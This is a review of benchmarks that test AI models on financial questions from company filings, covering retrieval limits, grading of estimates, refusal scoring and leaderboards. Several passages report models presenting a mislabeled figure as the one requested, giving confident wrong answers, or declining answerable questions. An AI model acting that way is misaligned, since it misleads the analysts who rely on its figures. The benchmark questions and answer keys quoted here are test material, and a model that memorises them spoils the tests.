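The researchers concluded that search is the main bottleneck. GPT-5's results support this, since it scored 33 points lower on comparisons when it had to rely on search, although it also had web access in the supplied-passage test. But Fin-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 scored only about 3% on comparisons even with the right passages, so even perfect search would not fix their results. GPT-5 also got more than half of the comparisons wrong or incomplete with the passages supplied.

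Another objection is that the search methods were simple. Each system searched the whole collection once, without first narrowing it to the companies and years in the question. On comparisons, the best method found only 9.73% of the needed passages in its top ten. Fin-RATE defines this measure as the share of questions with any right passage in the top ten, but that can't be correct, because the top result alone was right for 9.88% of questions. Merging BM25 with embedding search found fewer right passages than BM25 alone on all three kinds of question. T²-RAGBench reports the opposite, so this version of merged search may have been unusually weak.

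The researchers tried a better method themselves. They sorted the collection by company and year, had DeepSeek-V3 identify the companies and years in each question, and searched only the matching parts. On comparison questions, the share of needed passages in the top ten results rose by 12.76 points, to about 19%, and the share of the companies covered rose from 13.2% to 52.9%. On tracking questions, coverage of the right years rose from 94.6% to 98.7%. These are large gains from a small change, which supports the objection. But most of the needed passages for comparisons were still missing, and the researchers did not report whether the models' answers improved.

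Other work also suggests that search should identify the company first. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) reports that, in a test on 167,050 SEC filings from 10,511 companies, searching by similarity of meaning alone succeeded in only 3 of 15 attempts. The paper concludes that such a search needs a filter based on a fixed identifier, or a graph of linked records that can supply one. The test used only 20 questions and one model. *FinVeriQA* (2026) describes an agent that narrows its search to one company, its latest filing and the relevant section. This suits a question about Harrow's current risks, but an agent limited to the latest filing could not compare its wording with an earlier year's.

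Another approach is to train the search model on the mistakes it is likely to make. Shu and colleagues did this with hard negatives similar to FinRank's. In 38% of these, the company and measure were right but the period was wrong, and in 21% only the company or business unit was wrong. On FinQA, the share of right passages in the top five rose from 72.6% to 82.3%, but FinQA's questions do not compare companies.

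Chi, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *FinSAgent*, built a more elaborate search for SEC filings. Five agents, each responsible for a different kind of evidence, first look at summaries of the filings so that their queries use the companies' own terms. A separate model then lowers the rank of passages that resemble the question but are probably not valid evidence, such as risk warnings that many companies repeat. The system gave better answers than the alternatives on five sets of questions, including 100 from SECQUE. The researchers scored answer quality on Fin-RATE's five scales but did not use its questions, so their results don't show how far better search would raise Fin-RATE scores.

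*When Self-Verification Hurts* uses Fin-RATE's questions but gives the models the passages they need. Its method estimates whether a draft answer needs repair, checks one likely mistake, such as which year a figure belongs to, and allows only a small edit. This improved the Fin-RATE scores of all three small models tested. Across Fin-RATE, FinRank and FinQA, it fixed 14.6% of the missing or wrong parts of answers and damaged 2.1% of the correct ones. Most of the original faults therefore remained, even though the models did not have to search for the passages.

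## FinanceQA: questions the report does not fully answer

Fin-RATE has no questions on topics about which one of the companies disclosed nothing. Analysts often have to work on those topics, so *FinanceQA* (Mateega, Georgescu and Tang, 2025) includes questions that depend on figures the company does not disclose. The researchers work at AfterQuery, which supplies training data to AI developers.

### Four ways a report can fall short

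| Situation | Example from Harrow Tools | What an analyst would do |
|---|---|---|
| The company does not report the figure | The September amount of invoices sold to the bank | Estimate it and state the assumption |
| The company reports it under another definition | Free cash flow that adds back restructuring payments | Recalculate it, or say which definition the figure uses |
| The answer needs a source outside the filing | Whether the share price already reflects the risk to the dividend | Get the source, or say what is needed |
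| No outsider can find the answer | The price Harrow pays under a confidential steel contract | Say so |

A scorer that accepts only a number, or only "not found", will misjudge some of these cases. The requests that FinDER dropped for lack of evidence probably included all four situations.

### Why companies leave things out

Companies can leave out a good deal without breaking any rule, because US accounting standards do not apply to immaterial items, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably not consider important. In Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99 (1999), the SEC's staff accepted 5% as a first rule of thumb for materiality but warned companies not to rely on it alone, since a small misstatement can still matter if it turns a loss into a profit.

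The rules also let companies group small items together. The SEC's Regulation S-X requires a company to show separately any "other" current liability that exceeds 5% of total current liabilities, so smaller ones can share a line. A company generally has to report a business segment separately only if it makes up at least 10% of all segments' combined revenue, profit or assets.

Companies can leave some details out of their filings. IAS 7, the international standard on cash flow statements, encourages companies to separate spending that maintains their capacity from spending that expands it, but does not require them to. SEC rules call for US companies to describe their material commitments for capital spending and the general purpose of those commitments, but not to make that split. Companies may also black out terms in a contract they file if the terms are immaterial and the company treats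 them as confidential.

### What FinanceQA asks

The published scores are consistent with a set of 148 questions: 38 "basic", 46 "assumption-based" and 64 "conceptual". The basic and assumption-based questions all concern the retailer Costco. People who had worked at hedge funds, private equity firms or investment banks wrote the questions, using Costco's filing and two corporate finance textbooks. They were asked to write only questions they would find useful at work. They also marked the relevant sections of the filing, and the models received those sections, so FinanceQA does not test whether a model can find them.

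Basic questions need figures that are in the filing, but the system has to combine them as analysts do. For example, Mateega and colleagues expect the system to calculate how many days a company takes to pay its suppliers using the average of the opening and closing amounts owed, because the closing amount alone may be unusual.

Conceptual questions can be answered without a filing. One example is to find a company's EBITDA margin when its value is 2 times its sales and 5 times its EBITDA. Since 2 × sales = 5 × EBITDA, the margin is 2/5, or 40%.

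An assumption-based question asks for an estimate of Costco's "variable lease assets" in 2023. The filing gives the cost of variable leases but no such asset. The expected method assumes that assets and costs are in the same proportion for both kinds of lease:

variable lease assets = operating lease assets × (variable lease cost / operating lease cost)

Using invented figures of $2,000 million for operating lease assets, $250 million for operating lease cost and $50 million for variable lease cost, the estimate for variable lease assets is $400 million. This is a sensible way to fill a gap, but it may not be the only good answer. Under the US lease standard, a company excludes payments that vary with sales or usage from its lease assets. A system could reasonably reply that Costco has no variable lease assets on its balance sheet, but it would receive no credit.

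The researchers scored each answer 1 or 0. They argue that one missed adjustment can change the final figure considerably, and that an assistant that is 80% accurate saves little time because someone has to check every line. Those are fair reasons to be strict about arithmetic and sources, but weaker reasons to accept only one assumption, especially since the prompt asked the models for "a concise answer", which left little room to explain a different one.

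### Results by type of question

| Model | Basic | Assumption-based | Conceptual | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.7% | 2.2% | 62.5% | 39.2% |
| o1 | 42.1% | 2.2% | 85.6% | 48.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42.1% | 4.3% | 64.1% | 39.9% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 31.6% | 2.2% | 51.6% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o after extra training | 73.7% | 15.2% | 76.6% | 56.8% |

A score of 2.2% on the assumption-based questions means one right answer out of 46. The scores do not show how many of the other 45 answers were unreasonable and how many rested on a different but defensible assumption.

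The extra training used 9,078 examples, which software generated from a smaller set of questions that the same annotators had written about other companies. It raised GPT-4o's correct answers on the assumption-based questions from one to seven. Some of that gain may come from learning the annotators' conventions. In a training example about the retailer Dollar Tree, the answer for operating working capital is $2,876.2 million, which includes cash equal to 2% of sales. Including all the cash would give $2,949.0 million, and including none would give $2,264.1 million.

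Later models have done better overall. AfterQuery's *FinanceArena* ranks 19 of them, with o3 first at 54.1%, Grok 4 second at 49.3% and Nova Pro last at 20.3%. These scores appear under a heading for assumption-based questions, but that label is almost certainly a mistake. A score of 54.1% matches 80 correct answers out of 148, while no whole number of correct answers on the 46 assumption-based questions would produce it. The same page also gives an average of about 8.4% on assumption-based questions.

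Wizwand's *Financial Question Answering on FinanceQA*, a page that collects scores from elsewhere, lists 68.4 for GPT-5.1 and 63.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in February 2026. Neither percentage matches a whole number of correct answers out of 148, so the scores may be averages of several runs or come from a different version of the test. The page doesn't break the scores down by question type, so the gains could have come entirely from the basic and conceptual questions.

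### One missing figure, two defensible answers

Suppose Brackley Packaging, an invented company, reports operating cash flow of $900 million, total capital spending of $500 million and depreciation of $420 million. A fund manager asks how much cash is left after the spending needed to keep the existing plants running. Brackley does not disclose how much of its capital spending goes to maintenance.

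One analyst sets maintenance spending equal to depreciation, because depreciation roughly measures how fast the plants wear out, and gets 900 − 420 = $480 million. Another sets it at 70% of capital spending, because similar companies that publish the split spend about that share. That puts maintenance at $350 million and leaves $550 million. But depreciation reflects what the plants originally cost, which may be well below the cost of replacing them, and Brackley may not resemble the other companies.

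If the reference answer is 480, exact match marks the second analyst wrong. A more generous scorer could accept a range, such as $400 million (all capital spending is maintenance) to $550 million. Another could require a stated assumption and check that the arithmetic follows from it. These rules would mark five possible answers differently:

| Answer | Reference of 480 | Range of 400 to 550 | Stated assumption, correct arithmetic |
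|---|---|---|---|
| 480, using depreciation | Right | Right | Right |
| 550, using 70% of capital spending | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 480, no explanation | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 520, no explanation | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 450, using depreciation | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

The range is fair to the second analyst, but it also accepts an unexplained guess and a subtraction error. The last rule handles all five sensibly, though someone still has to judge whether the assumption is reasonable, because a system could state that maintenance is 5% of capital spending and then subtract correctly.

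A scorer could also give credit for testing how much the assumption matters. If Brackley pays $500 million in dividends, the two methods give dividend cover of 0.96 and 1.10, so the choice of method decides whether the dividend looks safe. Cash covers the dividend only if maintenance takes no more than 80% of capital spending, and the manager could ask the company whether it does. If the dividend were $300 million, the cover would be 1.6 or 1.8, and the manager could ignore the difference.

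### Figures with more than one correct reading

Reported figures cause a similar problem when the question doesn't specify the definition. For example, Meta's operating income for 2023 was $46.75 billion for the whole company and $62.87 billion for its Family of Apps segment. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) contains 173 questions with two correct answers each, one for a "default" reading and one for an "intended" reading. With the passage supplied, GPT-4o scored 37.0% against the default readings, and the same answers scored 12.1% against the intended ones.

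The pairing is debatable, because in the Meta example the "default" is the segment figure, though most analysts would assume the question meant the whole company. But the threefold difference shows how much a score can depend on which reading the benchmark's creators chose. Five models scored 90% to 95% when the researchers told them which reading to use, but the best scored 28.9% when the models had to find out by asking a simulated user.

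*Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) studied questions about Indian mutual funds, where a program can compute the right answer for every reading of a question. For example, one fund returned 14.72% a year under its low-fee plan and 13.97% under the other. The paper's standard for a good answer is close to what an analyst would do for Brackley. The system should use what it knows about the investor. If that doesn't settle which reading to use, it should state the basis it chose and name any alternative that would noticeably change the figure. It should ask only if it has no basis for an answer, and decline if the data cannot supply an answer.

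Older models rarely met this standard. When a data tool returned a single vaguely labeled figure that was not the one requested, three models gave 96 wrong answers out of 126, and they often presented the figure as what the user had asked for. When the tool returned every candidate figure with a clear label, they got 7 wrong. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol got 38 of 126 wrong with the vague label and mostly pointed out the problem or asked a question.

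### FailSafeQA: missing and irrelevant filings

Testing whether a system will decline to answer is easier when the whole document is missing. *Expect the Unexpected* (Kamble, Russak and colleagues, 2025) introduced FailSafeQA, which has 220 examples from 10-Ks of the late 1990s and 2010s, each cut to at most 25,000 tokens. A language model wrote the questions.

The researchers, at the AI company Writer, changed each example in several ways. Four changes should not affect the answer: adding spelling mistakes, cutting the question down to key terms, replacing financial terms with everyday wording, and adding scanning errors to the filing. Two others remove the answer by leaving out the filing or replacing it with an unrelated one, so the model should decline and say why.

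A model judge rated each response from 1 to 6, and a 4 or higher passed. Robustness (R) is the share of examples in which the model passes on the original and all four harmless changes. Context grounding (G) is the share of cases without the right filing in which the model properly declines. A combined score, called compliance, gives more weight to G:

compliance = 1.25 × R × G / (0.25 × G + R)

A system that always refuses has an R of 0, and one that always answers has a G of 0, so both score 0. These are five of the 24 models:

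| Model | R | Declines with no filing | Declines with an unrelated filing | G | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palmyra-Fin-128k | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| o3-mini | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

The most robust model, o3-mini, failed to decline properly in 41% of the cases that lacked the right filing. Writer's own model, Palmyra, came first, but only 0.01 ahead of Qwen2.5-32B. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are a poor guide to how current models perform.

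It is also easier to notice that a filing is unrelated than that the right filing omits one figure. *Show Your Work* comes closer to the second case by removing the page with the answer. Ten small models correctly replied "not found" to between 77.6% and 100% of such questions. The model with the perfect score, Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, answered only 42.3% of the answerable questions correctly with valid evidence, while Qwen3.5-9B scored 99% on refusals and 82.7% on answerable questions. A good refusal score is therefore not very informative without the score on answerable questions.

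### Refusing too often or inventing an answer

*K-FinHallu* (2026), a Korean benchmark for financial RAG, calls the two errors false refusal (declining to answer when the evidence is present) and false acceptance (answering when it is absent). A system can reduce one by making more of the other, and the scoring rule affects which error is preferable.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal 0, and a wrong answer loses c points. If a system's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p − c(1 − p) points on average, which is more than a refusal earns if p > c / (1 + c). Final-answer accuracy sets c to 0, so even a wild guess is worth making. With a penalty of 4 points, the system should answer only if its answer is more than 80% likely to be right. A manager who will act on the figure without checking it would want a high penalty, while one who checks everything might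 prefer a low one, because each refusal leaves the work undone.

Developers also have to decide when a system should withhold an answer. *FinRAG-12B* (2026) describes a banking model whose training data included 17,795 examples in which the passage was on the right topic but lacked the answer, and the target reply was "I don't know". *FinVerify* describes a checker that accepted fewer wrong answers than a model judge on one set of financial questions, but also rejected more right ones and left more for people to review.

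The trade-off between robustness and declining to answer is not fixed, though, and a better model can improve on both. In FailSafeQA, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4o were equally robust, but Qwen declined to answer far more reliably when it should have.

### Agents searching a crowded folder

Agents may also fail to distinguish evidence that is absent from evidence they have not found. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six models 41 questions about a synthetic folder of filings, credit memos, committee minutes and similar documents. In one question, the agent has to decide whether a fund may add to a holding, which depends on the fund's current value and a limit in its investment mandate.

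Each model tried each question three times with only the documents it needed, and three times with the whole folder.

| Model | Correct, needed documents only | Correct, whole folder | Whole folder: wrong without being forced | Whole folder: forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.9% | 78.9% | 9.8% | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.4% | 77.9% | 5.7% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.4% | 80.5% | 19.5% | 0% |
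| Qwen3.8-Max | 87.0% | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 67.5% | 32.5% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 82.9% | 74.0% | 25.2% | 3% |

The last column shows how often a model used up its search budget and had to answer with what it had found. Claude Fable 5 did so on more than half of its attempts, and 72% of those answers were right. The extra documents raised the cost per correct answer by 1.6 times for Muse Spark and 4.7 to 7 times for the others.

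The needed evidence was always in the folder, so the audit does not show what agents do when it is missing. The audit also required an answer and a confidence rating every time and gave no credit for declining, and no model declined. In the whole-folder test, 120 of the 167 wrong answers with a confidence rating (72%) had a rating of 80 or more out of 100. A third condition that removed the needed documents and kept the rest would test whether agents can recognize that the evidence is missing.

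Sánchez then audited the scoring program, which looked for the reference answer inside the response. It marked some correct answers wrong because of their wording, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". In a provisional rescoring, the share of wrong answers given with high confidence fell from 72% to about 50%. Two questions also conflicted with their source documents. Without those questions, the drop in accuracy was clearly larger than chance for only two models, Qwen3.8-Max and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

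### Whether such questions can be graded fairly

The main objection to assumption-based questions is that they can reward a system for guessing what the question's author had in mind. In the Sánchez audit, the reference answer to one question included a part that the question didn't ask for. Three models happened to include that part and earned all 12 of the correct marks, while the other three scored zero, so the flaw created a difference between models.

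Many benchmark creators therefore remove the gaps. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues had AI models write multiple-choice finance questions from textbooks and repair any with missing information or implicit assumptions. An expert who checked a random tenth of the questions found no wrong reference answers. *BigFinanceBench* (2026) states its assumptions in the question, and *DeepFinance* (2026) checks that its files are sufficient. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) includes imperfect records, but its rubrics exclude the parts of the work affected by missing information. These choices make the marks more reliable but don't test how a model handles gaps.

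One solution is for a test's creators to remove the answer themselves, so they can be sure it is missing. *Show Your Work* removes pages, and *RealFin* (2026) deletes conditions from professional exam questions. This method takes little effort and makes marking clear, but it covers only cases where the right response is to report the gap, not those where an analyst would estimate.

For estimates, a grader can assess how the system handled missing information instead of assessing the number it reached. *AgentHabit* (2026), which covers everyday tasks, has the grader find the first missing fact that could change the result. The grader then records whether the agent asked and waited, went ahead while asking, stated its assumptions, left them unstated, or silently omitted that part of the work. An analyst who used depreciation for Brackley and one who used 70% of capital spending would be graded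 the same if both stated their assumption.

The categories need careful definition. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tells its model judge to count both a plain "I don't know" and expressions of high uncertainty as declining to answer. That may suit general questions, but a manager would want to distinguish "Brackley does not disclose this" from "$480 million, though I am not certain".

People can apply such standards consistently, at least in a narrow field. When a finance-trained reviewer rechecked 50 answers for Yadav and colleagues, the reviewer agreed closely with the original marks on which were wrong (kappa 0.90). Model judges were less reliable. They caught mislabeled figures only when told what each data field meant, and still passed answers based on another reading that was never stated. A rubric for the Brackley question would have to include the fact that maintenance spending is undisclosed,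 and an expert would have to decide in advance which estimates of it are reasonable.

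## Finance Agent Benchmark and BigFinanceBench: grading an answer in parts

An analyst's answer usually has several parts, which a grader can mark separately. Two benchmarks in which agents search company filings grade answers this way. The Finance Agent Benchmark, run by the evaluation startup Vals AI, turns an expert's answer into a list of checks. BigFinanceBench, made by the financial software company Rogo, gives points for the steps of the derivation, so an agent can earn credit for sound work that ends in a wrong number.

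### The Finance Agent questions and tools

Bigeard, Nashold and colleagues (2025), in *Finance Agent Benchmark*, collected 537 questions from experts who had worked at banks, hedge funds and private equity firms. The questions fall into nine categories:

| Category | Example | Level | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative retrieval | Salesforce's revenue for one quarter | Easy | 102 |
| Qualitative retrieval | Microsoft's products and business model | Easy | 97 |
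| Numerical reasoning | Share of Amazon's revenue that came from AWS each year | Easy | 83 |
| Complex retrieval | Viking Therapeutics' most recent capital raise | Medium | 29 |
| Adjustments | Lemonade's adjusted EBITDA for 2024 | Medium | 43 |
| Beat or miss | Lam Research's quarterly revenue against management's projections | Medium | 69 |
| Trends | Airbnb's fastest-growing region, 2022 to 2024 | Hard | 33 |
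| Financial modeling | What Amazon could spend on acquisitions, using its cash and a set amount of debt | Hard | 47 |
| Market analysis | Revenue growth of five large technology companies | Hard | 34 |

More than half of the questions (282) are in the easy categories. For each question, the expert also supplied a reference answer, the source documents and the solution steps, and a second expert checked the calculations.

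The agent has four tools: a web search, a search of the SEC's EDGAR database, a tool that saves the text of a web page, and one that answers questions about saved text. The last two let it take a few facts from a long filing without reading the whole document into its working memory. The better models generally used the tools more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 12.1 turns per question and Llama 4 Maverick 3.5. Maverick sometimes tried to extract figures from documents that did not exist. But making many calls was not enough to do well. GPT-4o mini made 24.8 per question and often repeated a call that had just failed.

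### A list of checks in place of one answer

One question asks how gross profit per unit changed from 2019 to 2024 at Carvana, which sells used cars online. The expert answered that it rose from $2,852 to $7,196, or 20.3% a year, because of greater efficiency and new products such as loan fees. GPT-4o split that answer into five checks, one for each dollar figure, one for the growth rate and one for each cause. The researchers reviewed the checks by hand. A model judge marks each check separately, then looks for anything in the agent's answer that contradicts the expert's. The answer is correct only if it passes every check and contains no contradiction.

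This is a stricter test than comparing one number, but the checks depend heavily on what the expert wrote. The Carvana question does not ask why the figure changed, yet two of the five checks concern causes. An agent that gave only the two dollar figures and the growth rate would fail. Bigeard and colleagues had told GPT-4o not to create more checks than the question called for, but it seems to have done so here.

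As with Fin-RATE, an agent can add a false statement and still pass if the expert did not write about the same point. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* includes an answer about Netflix's share buybacks. The agent correctly found that purchases fell 78.72%, from 5,477,608 shares in the last quarter of 2023 to 1,165,827 a year later, but attributed the drop largely to higher share prices. Its own table shows that most of the decline came from lower spending. Multiplying each month's shares by the average price gives $2.5 billion in the first period and $0.9 billion in the second. If Netflix had spent $2.5 billion again at the higher prices, it would have bought about 3.2 million shares, a drop of 42%. The answer still received full marks because the expert had given only the share counts and the percentage.

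### Results in 2025 and the first revision

Bigeard and colleagues tested 22 models. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 46.8%, when each of the nine categories counted equally. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning led when every question counted equally, with 52.0% to o3's 51.4%. The scores were too close to rank the two models on either measure.

The experts took 16.8 minutes and cost $25.66 per question on average, while o3 took 3.1 minutes and cost $3.79. Neither figure includes the time someone would need to check the answer. The researchers conclude that AI is far behind human experts, but they used the experts' answers as the answer key and did not measure how often the experts were right.

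In early 2026, Vals AI revised the data and the grading. Finance professionals recruited by AfterQuery, the company behind FinanceQA, rechecked the questions, and fixed dates replaced many phrases whose meaning shifts over time, such as "current year". The judge began grading each answer three times and taking the most common verdict. By May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had scored 64.37% on the 337 questions that Vals AI keeps private.

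The revision did not remove every problem. The Salesforce example is a question about revenue in the quarter that ended on December 31, 2024. The company's quarters end in January, April, July and October, so no such quarter exists. A careful analyst would point this out and ask which quarter the manager meant.

### Version 2 and its dealbreakers

Vals AI released version 2 of its Finance Agent Benchmark on May 12, 2026. According to Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026), it has 927 questions, 450 of them private test questions, and also gives the agent a calculator and a tool for share prices. It replaces the easy retrieval categories with tasks such as valuing companies against their peers (comparables) and analyzing the prices paid in past takeovers (precedents).

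Each check now also has a weight, and some checks are "dealbreakers". An answer that fails a dealbreaker scores zero, and any other answer earns the weighted share of the checks it passes. If the two dollar figures were the dealbreakers in the Carvana question, an agent that left out the causes would lose only part of the credit, while one that got the 2024 figure wrong would score zero. This is closer to how a manager would react to the two answers. Three models judge the answers, and Vals AI runs every system three times.

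The best score on version 2 was 65.40%, by Gemini 4 Argon. Vals AI also reports an all-pass score, the share of questions on which an answer passes every check. It gives the best all-pass score as 50.88% in one place and 55.79% in another. The highest score in each category was 84.8% on earnings analysis, 60.5% on adjustments, 52.0% on comparables and 34.5% on financial modeling, where a mistake early in a long calculation affects everything after it.

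Every question is supposed to have one unambiguous answer, but Vals AI also wants the questions to depend on unstated industry conventions, so an agent has to work out which convention the author had in mind. A question about the health insurer Centene shows how hard it is to do both. US health insurers owe customers a rebate if they spend too small a share of premiums on medical care, and the question is whether Centene had to pay one in 2020 or 2025. The published answer is no, because the company as a whole spent 86.2% of premiums on care in 2020 and 91.9% in 2025, above the minimum of 80% or 85%.

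That answer passed every check. But as the answer mentions in a note, insurers must meet the minimum for each plan and state. Centene's accounts show $238 million owed under this rule at the end of 2020 and $294 million at the end of 2025. An agent could reasonably have answered "yes, on some plans", but might well have failed.

### The November 2026 leaderboard

Version 2.1 has since replaced version 2. Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* gives these results as of November 19, 2026:

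| Rank | Model | Score | Cost per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.47% | $4.83 | 3 min 28 s |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Neon | 68.56% | $5.85 | 20 min 32 s |
| 3 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.85% | $8.91 | 33 min |
| 6 | Inkling 2 Small | 67.54% | $0.18 | 4 min 56 s |
| 18 | Muse Ember | 63.83% | $0.06 | 1 min 29 s |
| 27 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 60.75% | $7.98 | 37 min 38 s |

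Claude Fable 5.2 scored two points higher than Inkling 2 Small but cost 27 times as much. A firm that has to check the answers anyway may be better off with the cheaper model.

The rise from 65.40% to 69.47% does not measure progress, because the two versions are not equally hard. Of the 38 highest-ranked models on version 2.1, 24 also have version 2 scores, and these scored seven points higher on average on version 2.1. Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 11 points and Gemini 4 Argon gained two, while Muse Spark Open lost about half a point and fell from third place to 28th. So a difference of a few points between models could easily depend on which version is used.

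The Finance Agent score also counts toward the *Vals Index*, Vals AI's overall ranking of models, which weights each sector by its share of the US economy. The score makes up half of the finance part and roughly a quarter of the whole index.

### BigFinanceBench: points for the derivation

Finance Agent's checks cover what the expert's answer contains. *BigFinanceBench*, published in June 2026, has 928 questions with rubrics that also cover how an analyst would reach the answer. Its authors worked at Rogo when they wrote the paper, though two have since moved to OpenAI. Rogo sells AI research software to investment banks, private equity firms and asset managers, and more than 35,000 finance professionals use it, according to Anthropic's *How Rogo evaluates frontier models for institutional finance*. Rogo's researchers ranked ten systems, none of which was Rogo's own.

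Fifty-two practitioners, mostly current and former investment bankers and private equity investors, wrote the questions between September 2025 and March 2026. For each question, one of twelve reviewers then independently redid the calculation and checked the rubric. Reviewers made substantive comments on or edits to at least 81% of the questions.

The rubrics contain 15,656 criteria worth 36,241 points, an average of about 17 criteria and 39 points per question. The rubric score is calculated as a share for each question and then averaged, so the largest rubric, with 192 criteria, affects the overall result no more than the smallest.

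Each criterion has to follow five rules:

| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Binary | The judge can answer yes or no |
| Precise | It gives the exact value and period, such as a share count for a specific quarter |
| Atomic | It covers one thing, so the inputs, the formula and the result of a growth rate get separate criteria |
| Self-contained | The judge can mark it without reading any other criterion |
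| Weighted | It is worth 1 to 10 points, with a substantial share of the total for the final answer |

The agent has 50 steps in which to search the web and EDGAR, open pages, run Python code and submit its answer. Two model judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, then mark each criterion and the final answer. Unlike Fin-RATE's judges, they receive the agent's searches, the documents' text and the calculations as well as the reply, so they can check whether a figure came from a source. They do not receive any of the agent's private reasoning.

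### The Udemy question, step by step

Udemy sells online courses, and its business customers pay by subscription. One question is how fast the annual recurring revenue from those customers would grow from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026 if new customers added $25 million and customers as a whole renewed at the net dollar retention rate that Udemy reports for large customers. Net dollar retention is what existing customers now spend as a share of what they spent a year earlier.

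The recurring revenue was $527.20 million and the large-customer rate was 97%, so the calculation is

527.20 × 0.97 + 25 = 536.38

(536.38 − 527.20) / 527.20 = 1.74%

Udemy also reported a rate of 93% for all its business customers, and both rates appear in the same search results. Suppose one agent uses 93% by mistake:

527.20 × 0.93 + 25 = 515.30

(515.30 − 527.20) / 527.20 = −2.26%

It would report a fall in revenue instead of growth. Suppose a second agent does everything correctly until the last step, where it divides the increase by the new total, 536.38, and gets 1.71%. The rubric would score the two agents like this:

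| Criterion | Points | Agent that uses 93% | Agent that divides by the wrong total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring revenue was $527.20 million | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The large-customer rate is 97% | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Retained revenue is recurring revenue times that rate | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Retained revenue is $511.38 million | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| New customers add $25 million | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The 2026 figure is retained revenue plus new revenue | 2 | 2 | 2 |
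| The 2026 figure is $536.38 million | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| The increase is $9.18 million | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Growth is 1.74% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 32 | 6 | 22 |

The paper gives the increase 1 point in one table and 3 points in another. Both tables list a total of 32, which matches the 3-point figure, since 1 point would make the total 30.

The first agent therefore earns 6 of the 32 points, or 19%. A strict judge might give it only 4, because it multiplied by the overall rate instead of the large-customer rate. A generous judge might give it 9. In the paper's example of a perfect run, the agent earned the 3 points for the 97% rate as soon as the figure appeared in its search results, before the agent had used it. An agent that saw both rates and chose the wrong one might earn those points too.

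The agent made one mistake, and all its arithmetic after that was correct. But the precise rule ties each later criterion to the exact value, so the agent lost 26 points. A school examiner might give credit for a correct method that starts from a wrong number, but here the only such credit is the 4 points for the two formulas. The second agent made an equally small mistake but lost only 10 points because the mistake came last, so the number of points lost depends a good deal on where an error occurs.

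The results below compare four ways of scoring the same question, assuming that the final percentage is the only dealbreaker. They include an agent that gives the right answer without showing any work.

| Answer | Final-answer accuracy | Rubric score | With a dealbreaker | All criteria must pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.74%, full derivation | Right | 100% | 100% | Right |
| −2.26%, from the 93% rate | Wrong | 19% | 0% | Wrong |
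| 1.71%, from the wrong total | Wrong | 69% | 0% | Wrong |
| 1.74%, no work shown | Right | 31% | 31% | Wrong |

Only the rubric score separates the two wrong answers, which is useful because one would lead the manager to think revenue is shrinking and the other is off by 0.03 percentage points. The rubric score also ranks the unexplained right answer below the explained wrong one. That ranking makes sense if another analyst has to check the work, but much less sense if the manager only needs the number.

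### Results for ten models

Rogo's researchers ran each model three times on every question. The last column shows results on version 2 of the Finance Agent Benchmark for the models tested on both benchmarks.

| Model | Rubric score | Final-answer accuracy | Gap | Finance Agent v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8% | 41.5% | 17.3 | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.8% | 44.3% | 14.5 | 51.8% |
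| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.5% | 38.4% | 20.1 | 51.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 54.9% | 35.7% | 19.2 | 44.8% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 47.3% | 30.0% | 17.3 | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | 45.2% | 26.6% | 18.6 | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.0% | 26.2% | 16.8 | 42.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.7% | 34.9% | 5.8 | 43.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34.7% | 20.8% | 13.9 | – |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.3% | 6.6% | 15.7 | 45.4% |

These models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier and include none of the current leaders on the Finance Agent list. The best model on version 2 of that benchmark scored 14 points above Claude Opus 4.7, so newer agents would probably beat 58.8% here too.

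The top three models are almost level on both benchmarks, which is some evidence that the two measure similar skills. GPT-5.4 Mini, however, matched Kimi K2.6 on Finance Agent but came last by a wide margin on BigFinanceBench, so its settings or the software around it may have mattered as much as its ability. In 46% of its attempts, it ended with a plain reply and never called the tool for submitting an answer. Gemma did the same in 83%.

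The researchers concluded that these models skipped the work and answered from memory. Memory alone seems unlikely to explain how Gemma got 20.8% of the answers right, since GPT-4-Turbo without documents answered only 9% of FinanceBench's easier questions correctly. Gemma probably did search in many of its attempts and then typed the answer instead of submitting it.

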